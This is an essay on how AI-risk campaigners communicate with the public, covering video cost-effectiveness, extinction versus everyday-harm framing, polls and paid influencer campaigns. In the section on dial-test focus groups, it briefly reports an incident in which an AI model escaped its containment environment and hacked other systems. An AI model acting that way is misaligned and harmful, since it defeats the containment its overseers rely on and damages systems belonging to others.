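Cost accounts for a factor of three in the difference between the two estimates. Abramovitch had used $24,000, while Trazzi counted only four weeks of paid work at $2,000 each, or $8,000. Abramovitch replied that Trazzi had posted since 15 June, so the real figure was 13 weeks and $26,000. Abramovitch had counted unpaid time for everyone else too, and Trazzi told him to go ahead with the higher number.

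Viewing time explains the remaining factor of seven. Shortly before publication, Abramovitch asked Trazzi for total viewing time but received the number of views, and multiplied it by guesses about the clips' length and the share of each that people watched. TikTok doesn't make the total easy to find, so Trazzi later had to add it up by hand. It came to 4.15 million minutes between 15 June and 10 September, roughly ten times what Abramovitch had assumed.

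Quality weights played no part in the gap between 18 and 389, even though Trazzi at first called both figures quality-adjusted. A score of 389 on a cost of $8,000 implies about 3.1 million plain viewer-minutes. With the quality weight of 0.1 that Abramovitch had given the clips, the same score would require 31 million, far more than they ever received. Trazzi himself later described the 18 as plain viewer-minutes per dollar. The weights matter only once they are applied to both sets of figures:

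| Figures used | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | With Abramovitch's weight (0.1) | With Trazzi's weight (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's original | about 430,000 | $24,000 | 18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | about 3.1 million | $8,000 | 389 | 39 | 389 |
| Trazzi's full count, Abramovitch's cost | 4.15 million | $26,000 | 160 | 16 | 160 |

The last row uses the best data for both inputs, and the two of them still differ by a factor of ten, entirely because they disagree about quality. Trazzi's clips are about as cost-effective as a Super Bowl advertisement at 16 QAVMs per dollar, and comparable to the good YouTube channels at 160.

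Most of that tenfold difference comes from the fidelity scores. Abramovitch gave the clips 0.1, arguing that excerpts from other people's podcasts don't get a message across well. Trazzi originally gave them 0.9, but agreed to halve it to 0.45 after Neel Nanda objected that no TikTok could deserve 0.9, since most people are idly scrolling and never engage properly. Trazzi also rated the audience at 3 instead of 2, reasoning that it was older and richer than one might expect on TikTok.

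Trazzi's defence was that the clips people spend the most time on are two to four minutes long, and that a fair number of people finish them. For the most popular one, with 1.4 million views, TikTok reported that 15.5% of viewers watched to the end and 11,000 people followed the account. These are decent numbers for TikTok, but nobody asked those viewers what they had understood, so it's unclear whether 0.1 or 0.45 is more accurate.

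### Is the sixtieth minute worth as much as the first?

The formula counts every minute equally. Michael Dickens, a commenter on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, thought this was a serious mistake, because the hundredth minute probably matters far less to a viewer than the first. When Dickens re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips moved to the top with 217. AI in Context was second with 36, and Rational Animations got 5.

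Dickens also tried a compromise, the geometric mean of views and viewer-minutes per dollar, which put AI in Context first and Trazzi fifth. But this ranking used a mistaken figure for Trazzi's viewing time. With the corrected figure, Trazzi's clips would come first on that measure too. People who favour depth therefore need to show that a minute of a long video is worth much more than a minute of a clip, because the attention data alone don't support their view.

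Abramovitch thinks it is, and asked when anyone had last taken action because of a video under a minute long. Another commenter replied that basically nobody acts because of any video, and that a clip instead gets the feed to show people more of the same. Abramovitch does accept that returns diminish somewhat. He wasn't sure whether he would rather have 100 million people watch for two minutes or 4 million watch for an hour, but he was fairly sure he would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. That implies he values a minute of the long video at around 60% of a minute of the short one, so he was right that a straight line isn't a terrible approximation to his own preferences, though other people's may be quite different.

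Advertising prices offer a less personal test. Drew Spartz, commenting on the same post, said that YouTube advertising on long videos brings in roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views, while views of short videos are worth 10 to 100 times less to advertisers and sponsors. Spartz had decided against making short videos for this reason, because creators who make only those are notoriously bad at getting their audiences to buy a product or join a group, let alone a protest. But within long videos, returns do seem to diminish. Spartz earned about $4 per thousand views on a ten-minute video and $7 on one four times as long. (He put the difference down to YouTube showing more advertisements in the longer one.)

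This is probably the best evidence in the exchange that long videos influence people more, since companies lose money if they get it wrong. But it's evidence about selling things. A viewer who wouldn't buy a mattress on a TikToker's recommendation might still become slightly more worried about AI, and campaigners who want salience are trying to make a great many people slightly worried.

### What 80,000 Hours paid for an hour

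80,000 Hours has published the fullest accounts of any long-form project. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) covers the retelling of *AI 2027* and a second video about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, calling itself MechaHitler. The team expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and it had 8.9 million by late December 2025.

| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
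|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Staff time | about 450 hours | about 450 hours (assumed) |
| Total cost | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share viewed | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

People watched both videos for a little over nine minutes per view, which is a long time for something most of them hadn't gone looking for. The first video got about 525 raw viewer-minutes per dollar and the second about 144, slightly below the 160 for Trazzi's clips. An expensive, cinematic video that reached millions of people therefore got about as much viewing time per dollar as a daily stream of podcast clips, and which was the better investment depends on how valuable that viewing time was.

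The total costs depend on how one values staff time, though the differences are small compared with other disagreements on this subject. A few months earlier, 80,000 Hours had told Abramovitch that the first video cost $126,000, because it had valued the team's time at about $75,000 rather than $110,000.

Messinger attributes the videos' success mostly to craft. Phoebe Brooks, the producer and editor, came from film and gave them a look that stood out on YouTube. This was somewhat accidental, since the team had been aiming for something more like a news explainer. Aric Floyd, the presenter, is a former actor who knows the subject well. The first video told a story with a strong opening and an emotional ending, and people shared it. It got 4% of its traffic from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the second. The team kept testing new titles and thumbnails after launch, which Messinger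 considers crucial.

The first video also benefited from promotion by 80,000 Hours in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people. Other channels, including the BBC World Service, also did unusually well with *AI 2027*, so the scenario was probably a large part of the appeal. An enthusiastic recommendation from Hank Green didn't noticeably increase views of the second video, though it seems to have brought in subscribers.

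The first video made this way took about nine weeks and the second about eleven, and writing the script was the main bottleneck. The team was still changing both scripts at the last minute, which led to reshoots. A single round of editing could involve more than 200 comments. Chen and Abramovitch might have guessed beforehand that many cheap videos would be the best value for money. Chen took AI in Context's result as evidence against that, but the result came from one video. Messinger warned at the time that the next would probably do worse, and it got less than a third of the views for slightly more money.

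Messinger acknowledges that no one knows much about the value of an hour watched. Compared with people who read the 80,000 Hours website, viewers are less likely to be the people the organisation most wants to reach and are probably paying less attention. But far fewer of them would have found 80,000 Hours on their own. Messinger thinks an hour of video could reasonably be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour of reading.

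If an hour of viewing is worth a third of an hour's reading, the first video bought the equivalent of an hour's reading for $0.33. If it is worth a three-hundredth, the price rises to $33, and to $117 for the second video. Messinger says that even the low estimate compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, but he doesn't give those programmes' costs, so outsiders can't check this. The hundredfold range is ten times as wide as the gap between Abramovitch and Trazzi over the quality of the clips. If the people who made these videos can't narrow it, fine distinctions between channels don't mean much.

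The team tracks views and hours but has no good data on who is watching or whether the videos change anyone's behaviour. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure what they should do. In the comments, a staff member at an animal charity evaluator asked what exactly the project was trying to achieve, explaining that animal welfare funders have heard many calls for more documentaries without clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger replied in January 2026 that the team hadn't settled on a final measure, didn't know how much impact it was having, and hoped to have more clarity within a quarter or two.

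In March the channel released a third video, based on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, announced that the first two videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views. They said they had tried harder to make the next steps clear and had built a new page directing people to more background, skills or opportunities. This is close to what Brinkman recommends, and it should at least make clicks easier to count. One commenter thought the video might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one, but nobody answered in the thread.

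### Exposure and learning

Martin Percy, a London director who makes interactive films, thinks an honest title for Chen and Abramovitch's comparison would refer to cost per view. YouTube was built for advertisers, who need to know whether people saw something and don't much care whether they understood it, so its data can show what a minute of viewing costs but not whether the viewer learned anything. Another commenter compared using QAVMs to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents.

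This criticism is right about what the formula measures but slightly unfair to its creators, because the fidelity weight is meant to capture how well viewers receive the message. However, Abramovitch set that weight by watching a lot of videos and forming an opinion, so the only part of the formula that concerns learning isn't based on any information from viewers.

Trazzi would rather measure action. His example was Siliconversations, a small channel that made a video solely to get people to email their representatives about AI. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, a rate of 2.5%. Emails are easy to count, but counting them would undervalue a video that starts someone on a three-year path to a new career, which is the effect Miles's admirers value.

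Percy's own answer is to make viewers do something during the video. In Percy's workshops on AI, which combine film with questions, participants say at the start and end how important they think the AI revolution is. On average, the share comparing it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to 40%. That is a large shift, but people gave both answers in the same session, run by someone with a view on the matter, and there was no comparison group. The question also measures agreement more than understanding. Percy has stronger evidence from another field. Percy, who made an interactive film that teaches resuscitation, says peer-reviewed research found that people who learned from it did 29% better six months later than people trained face to face.

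Donors have been slow to fund this kind of work. In *The Race to Superintelligence*, Percy proposed an interactive science fiction film for YouTube in which viewers would make the key decision about AI. The project raised nothing on Manifund.

An economics undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most direct attempt to fix the formula, asking for $14,800 on Manifund to study how QAVMs relate to what people understand. The student planned to hold eight 90-minute watch parties on campus, with ten participants each, and record how well they followed the videos and whether they wanted to know more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments for about 50 videos, and four experts would check the scoring rules. The results would replace some of the guesswork in the quality weights.

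The idea is sensible and very cheap, at less than a tenth of the cost of either 80,000 Hours video. But eighty people in Berkeley who are paid $40 an hour to watch will watch much more closely than someone with a phone on a bus, so the study would be more useful for comparing videos than for estimating what a typical view is worth. Percy gave the project $50. It does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

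## The case for starting with harms people already fear

Supporters of reach and supporters of depth disagree about how to spend money on videos, but most of them want viewers to end up worried about extinction. Others think extinction is the wrong place to begin. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that years of publicity about extinction risk have not produced a mass movement, and that campaigns should start with jobs, children and relationships. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they think people who respond this way are unusual. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that uses media and research to raise public concern about AI.

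### Three barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues think the extinction message is hard to absorb for three psychological reasons. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then grab people's attention but soon lose it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk.

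The theory is less well supported than this implies. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook et al., 2019), 21 labs repeated one of the theory's classic experiments with 2,220 participants and could not reproduce the result under any conditions. *Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports further failures to replicate. In a standard experiment of this kind, people write about their own death and later rate a patriotic essay, which is quite different from watching a TikTok video, so even a solid result might not apply there.

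The paper's own examples also fit its argument poorly. Its best case of a story that gripped the public is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, after conversations with a chatbot. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected opinion and policy. They say this was because viewers had grown up with images of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but it suggests the obstacle is unfamiliarity rather than death.

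Another barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling. This bias is well established in experiments, and even educated people who know about it have it. Much of the urgency about AI depends on such growth, because systems that help build better ones could improve faster and faster. Someone who expects steady progress will find a scenario like *AI 2027* unrealistic.

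But communicators can reduce this barrier. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people became more supportive of distancing once they understood how fast the virus could spread. According to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, people also make smaller errors when they are given the time cases take to double rather than the daily growth rate. Neither experiment was about AI, but a video about AI could easily give doubling times. The barrier is therefore a better reason to explain the growth well than to change the subject.

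The remaining barrier is that an AI takeover has no connection to anything in the viewer's life. Here Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better after relating it to oneself, but viewers who remember a warning won't necessarily act on it.

Two newer experiments in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are more relevant to campaigners. Participants spent a few minutes writing about their own lives under a policy failure, while an AI system suggested what might come next. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding that delayed a medical appointment. The other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert-written story on the same subject, the exercise made the issue feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's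 answers vary). Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and the science-funding group did not differ reliably from people who had written about something unrelated.

An unfamiliar danger can still feel personal, as an attack on satellites can even though few people have lived through one. This offers some hope to campaigners who would rather make extinction feel closer than leave it out. The example also shows that a risk can feel closer without people's views on policy changing much.

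Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all three barriers from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI. Their evidence on AI itself is mostly search data. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when hundreds of experts signed a statement on the risk, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news coverage of suicides in August 2025. They concede that search patterns are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation. Search data may also miss much of the concern, since someone who has just watched a video about extinction has little reason to look up the phrase.

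### What people say worries them

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Slightly more respondents were concerned about "AI replacing human relationships" (60%) than about AI disruption "leading to mass unemployment" (57%). Among parents, 52% would worry if their child became friends with an AI, and more than two-thirds would worry if the child fell in love with one.

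These figures don't show that extinction is a weak subject. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as for relationships and slightly more than for jobs. Knowing that someone is concerned about all three doesn't tell us which would make them write to a legislator.

The public ranked AI itself low among important problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Seismic interprets this to mean that people see AI as something that makes their other problems worse. A later Swedish survey, reported by Futurion (2026), a think tank that worked with Seismic, asked directly how AI will change various problems within five years. Swedes were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment. Concern about unemployment seems to be growing. In the United States, 71% of adults expect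 AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Seismic also sorted respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes and looked for those most likely to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend concentrating on two. Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs. World Guardians are older, more affluent and feel fairly safe at work, but they are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. World Guardians suggest that personal stakes aren't essential, at least for people who already vote and sign petitions.

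A June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters provides better evidence that believing in extinction isn't enough to make people prioritize AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still didn't rank AI as important. But the 6% includes people worried about jobs, children or anything else to do with AI, so those worries hadn't made AI a priority for many voters either.

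### Eighteen messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested the themes against each other with 1,063 people in the United States, to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four of the 18 messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

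Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by the three about children, which also performed most consistently. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. The results are less uniform than the abstract's claim that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". It ranked last or second-to-last for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, an important audience for short-form video.

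The method ranks messages only against each other, so it can't show whether the lowest-ranked one would move people more than hearing nothing, and nobody in the test signed or sent anything. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the mental health score, and a poorly worded extinction message could have lowered the extinction score in the same way.

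Present harms did not always do better than catastrophic ones. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and beat both inequality and mental health. This may be partly because people can picture a bomb.

Jobs were the winning theme, but a worry people already have doesn't necessarily turn into a demand for new laws. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment with similar results. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to receive no date. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about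 unemployment but barely changed their support for retraining, a basic income or other government responses. People may be easier to persuade now that more of them expect job losses.

### From chatbots to superintelligence

Starting with other harms makes sense for people concerned mainly with extinction only if it eventually leads to policies that reduce that risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think it can, and compare the process to the way separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems.

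The paper describes how this could fail. Legislators might impose age limits on chatbots and consider the problem solved. The coalition could also split over its goals, because a complete halt to AI development might cause a recession and eliminate some of the jobs that other members joined to protect.

A campaign can also cover familiar harms and catastrophe in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe and ended with proposed regulations. In the first round, it cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this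 fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Then details emerged of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the environment meant to contain it and hacked other systems. Engagious replaced the executives in the script with the incident, and reports that talk of catastrophe stopped sounding like fearmongering. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

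This is encouraging but thin evidence for people who want to talk about extinction. Engagious published no scores, changed other parts of the script between rounds and doesn't describe any group that heard about catastrophe first, so nobody can tell how much the order mattered. Participants in the first round supported the proposed rules, which included incident reporting and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners who want those laws may not need to convince anyone about extinction.

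### Why some creators still lead with extinction

Many creators lead with extinction because that is what they are worried about. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone but only makes videos about job losses is leaving out what they consider most important. Changing the subject halfway can also look like bait. Luc Brinkman of Lens Academy, for instance, has suggested offering people who fear for their jobs a free half-hour course on which jobs AI will replace first, then using the same ideas to show them that humanity could lose control. Brinkman insists that the course should really help people with their worries about work. But someone who came for career advice and left with a warning of extinction might reasonably feel tricked.

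Brinkman also doubts that attention to everyday harms does much to address existential risk unless creators connect the two. He expects videos on familiar worries to get more views, but warns creators not to conclude that these videos work better, because they are meant to draw in people who might later watch more difficult material.

Content about extinction can also attract a large audience, as AI in Context's retelling of *AI 2027* did with millions of views. But an account's content on other AI topics can be more popular than its content on extinction, as it was for Michaël Trazzi. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *AI 2027* as an example of content that temporarily won attention without producing public action. The view counts don't refute that claim, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people can't face the subject.

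Some campaigners say voters have become more willing to discuss existential risk from AI. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer's account of canvassing for politicians friendly to AI safety, says this openness seems to have changed within about six months. Less experienced volunteers had similar conversations. But people who stop to talk to a canvasser aren't typical voters, and willingness to talk about AI may come more from concern about jobs than about extinction.

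### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Other critics worry instead that extinction already gets too much attention. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial's view. Some critics add that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by drawing attention away from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

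In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses recorded in advance. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers kept the style consistent by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to resemble those of the *New York Times*. The 10,800 participants came from an online panel: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

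Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (1–5 scale)* | – | +0.25 (1–5 scale)*; +0.31 (1–10 scale) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (1–5 scale)* | – | +0.12 (1–5 scale); +0.14 (1–10 scale) |
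| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (1–10 scale) | +0.07 (1–10 scale) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (1–10 scale) | +0.11 (1–10 scale) |

*Statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

The studies found little evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Only one rating of immediate harm fell, by 0.42 in Study 2. That drop narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger Study 3 found a small increase instead. Across all groups in Study 3, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

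These results also count against the first of the three barriers, a defensive reaction to thoughts of death. Reading five headlines about extinction made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, when a defensive reaction should have made them dismiss the idea. But the effect was small, and people can believe in a risk without campaigning about it.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, cites the experiments to argue that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems. Survey respondents can rate every risk highly, but an editor has only one front page and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. If years of extinction coverage led a newspaper to drop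 a story about biased hiring software, the participants would not have known about the missing story.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test that claim, researchers would have to follow newsrooms, parliaments and grant-makers over time.

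### CJ the X and the missing enemy

CJ the X, the Plz Don't Kill Us mentor who has also advised MIRI on communications, made a more basic complaint to Transformer. The people warning that AI might kill everybody, CJ said, "use AI more than anybody I know" and love it, so the public sees them as part of Silicon Valley. Transformer's reporter adds that most anger at AI is about an industry pushing its way into people's lives without their consent, rather than about extinction.

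On this view, a campaign about jobs could fail as badly as one about extinction if it doesn't identify a wrongdoer. CJ's examples of moral arguments are that billionaires are evil, aimed at the left, and that AI weakens traditional family values, aimed at the right. The programme's founders are libertarians who generally dislike telling governments what to do, except about AI development. They make neither argument, so CJ doubts they can reach anyone who doesn't already agree with them. Becca, a fellow and opera singer, had a similar concern at a protest in July 2026, where one poster demanded "our glorious transhumanist future back". She said it made the movement "very dunkable".

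Some polling supports CJ. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, one of the two statements with the highest net agreement among American voters was that AI was working to install "a rich and powerful elite". In British tests in *UK Compass*, the most persuasive policy messages named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages that held nobody responsible did well at first, but they lost support when people thought about them, and they divided people along party lines.

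The 18-message test is evidence against CJ's argument for the left. Inequality, the theme closest to that argument, did poorly overall, although it appealed most to people aged 25 to 34. But saying AI will widen inequality isn't quite the same as blaming a billionaire, so CJ could still be right that the message needs a villain.

CJ advises the organisers that they "need to be losing control of the narrative", but doubts that they are willing to "let go of being right". They would have reason to hesitate. A creator who tells conservative parents that AI is undermining the family may build a large and loyal audience, but that audience might be satisfied with a ban on AI companions for children and have no interest in limits on superintelligence.

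## The case against emotional and paid-for campaigns

Some critics object to these campaigns regardless of which harm the campaigns emphasise. They accuse a few rich donors of paying to make public concern look widespread, and say that predictions of doom mostly help AI companies sell their products. They also worry that the donors' money has split policymakers into camps, and that constant alarm could push some people towards violence or despair.

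### A few donors

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, blames public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt says a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk. The donors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down", not grassroots.

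Much of the money does come from very few people, but the $1 billion isn't an advertising budget. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation and by far the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's map, has also funded technical research at AI companies. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's programme for creators would take more than 800 years to spend $1 billion.

As evidence that the money changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides Dustin Moskovitz's donations, so the gap could have other causes. Campaigners also began paying creators on any significant scale only in 2025, the year Sacks made the accusation, which left little time for those payments to affect opinion.

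Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". They worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. Polls mostly support this. If donors had spent a fortune making Americans afraid of extinction, it would probably rank higher among their worries. Adelstein also said that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. That is true, but it doesn't address the charge that they are making the belief look more popular than it is.

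People who invest in AI have made similar accusations about other opponents. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes wealthy investors who suspect, despite a lack of evidence, that China is paying Americans to oppose data centres. Investors in an unpopular technology may find it easier to believe that someone is secretly paying its opponents than to accept that people dislike it.

### What viewers are told

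Astroturfing means making an organised, funded effort look spontaneous. A paid campaign counts as astroturfing only if the audience can't tell who is behind it.

Advertising law only partly addresses undisclosed payments. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects creators to disclose clearly any payment that might affect how far people trust their endorsement of a product. Britain's advertising code requires advertisements to be obviously recognisable as advertisements. Regulators wrote these rules mainly for people selling things, and it's less clear how they apply when a nonprofit pays for a video about AI risk.

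Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* defines an endorsement on YouTube as a video made for an advertiser that contains a message reflecting the creator's own opinions or experiences. It defines a sponsored video as one that a company has financed in whole or in part, usually without working its message directly into the content. Hank Green has his own doubts about extinction, so viewers shouldn't take the SciShow episode that ControlAI paid for as his personal endorsement of ControlAI's view, though somebody who watched only that episode might well do so.

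Green defended his independence by pointing to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, his guests included critics of AI company hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "I take all of these points of view seriously," Green wrote. The interviews show that he covers the subject without being paid to, but not whether he would have made that SciShow episode without ControlAI's money.

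Fellowships are harder to judge. When applications opened for Plz Don't Kill Us, the investor Marc Andreessen called the world behind it "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Transformer asked fellows and organisers about the charge of astroturfing, and most were unconcerned. "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure," said Camden, one of the fellows. Another, Wyn, argued that artists have always needed resources and that audiences still decide whose work they like. The reporter dismissed the issue as a red herring, but Transformer's publisher isn't neutral, since it runs a fellowship that trains and funds journalists.

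Camden conceded more than he had to, since the organisers recruited in public and MIRI's part in the funding is known. But the critics have a point about later posts. A creator who lived rent-free at Lighthaven in July and posts about extinction in December may have no sponsor to name, and most viewers will assume the idea had no particular source.

### The industry's own campaigns

Andreessen's complaint came a couple of weeks after his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, finished an eight-week bootcamp for content creators in San Francisco. The firm has also backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections) that supports the AI industry. By February 2026 the super PAC had raised more than $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*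 (2026).

Leading the Future's nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements for federal rather than state regulation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) calls it a "dark money" organisation because it doesn't have to name its donors. Andreessen used the same phrase about the safety movement.

Build American AI has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect their contact details, or roughly a dollar a name. The advertisements asked people to help America "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Some appeared to support regulation, with lines such as "Congress must act now", but the group's template letter to legislators asked them to clear away unnecessary rules. The names seem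 to belong to real people, but it's hard to know how many understood what they were joining.

The nearest equivalent to paid safety creators is probably a set of campaigns that Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* uncovered in November 2026. Over more than a year, upwards of 80 influencers on X shared links to articles that mostly favoured the industry, some defending chip sales to China and others attacking "AI doomers". The links passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship, but one did and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks.

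This evidence is indirect, because the reporter inferred the payments from how the links worked. Urban Legend declined to comment, and in most cases the client is unknown. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line. Model Republic is also not neutral, since it belongs to a watchdog, The Midas Project. Still, if the inference is right, these posts fit the definition of astroturfing much better than a SciShow episode with a known sponsor, or a video by a creator whom the Future of Life Institute requires to disclose its support.

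The safety side is also open to criticism. Public First Action, which opposes Leading the Future, describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor when Transformer checked was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

The industry also has far more money than the safety campaigns. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported in August that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash, enough to fund the Future of Life Institute's creator programme for four decades. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups at over $180 million before the midterm elections. That total includes money from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it doesn't all support the same side. The safety campaigns still aren't spontaneous, but it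 is odd to single them out.

### Does doom sell?

Another group of critics thinks the warnings are good for business. AI is very expensive and its profits are still speculative, so companies need investors and customers to believe in its power. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation, and that a system able to do that could surely handle routine work such as answering email. He points out that AI leaders called for a moratorium in March 2023 and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars.

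Other writers doubt that the warnings are honest. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes apocalyptic claims as "a tried-and-true way to build market hype" and shape regulation, and says the public meanwhile suffers from pollution, disinformation and faked nude images. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also sees such claims as a way to attract press and investors, and considers environmental damage the greater threat.

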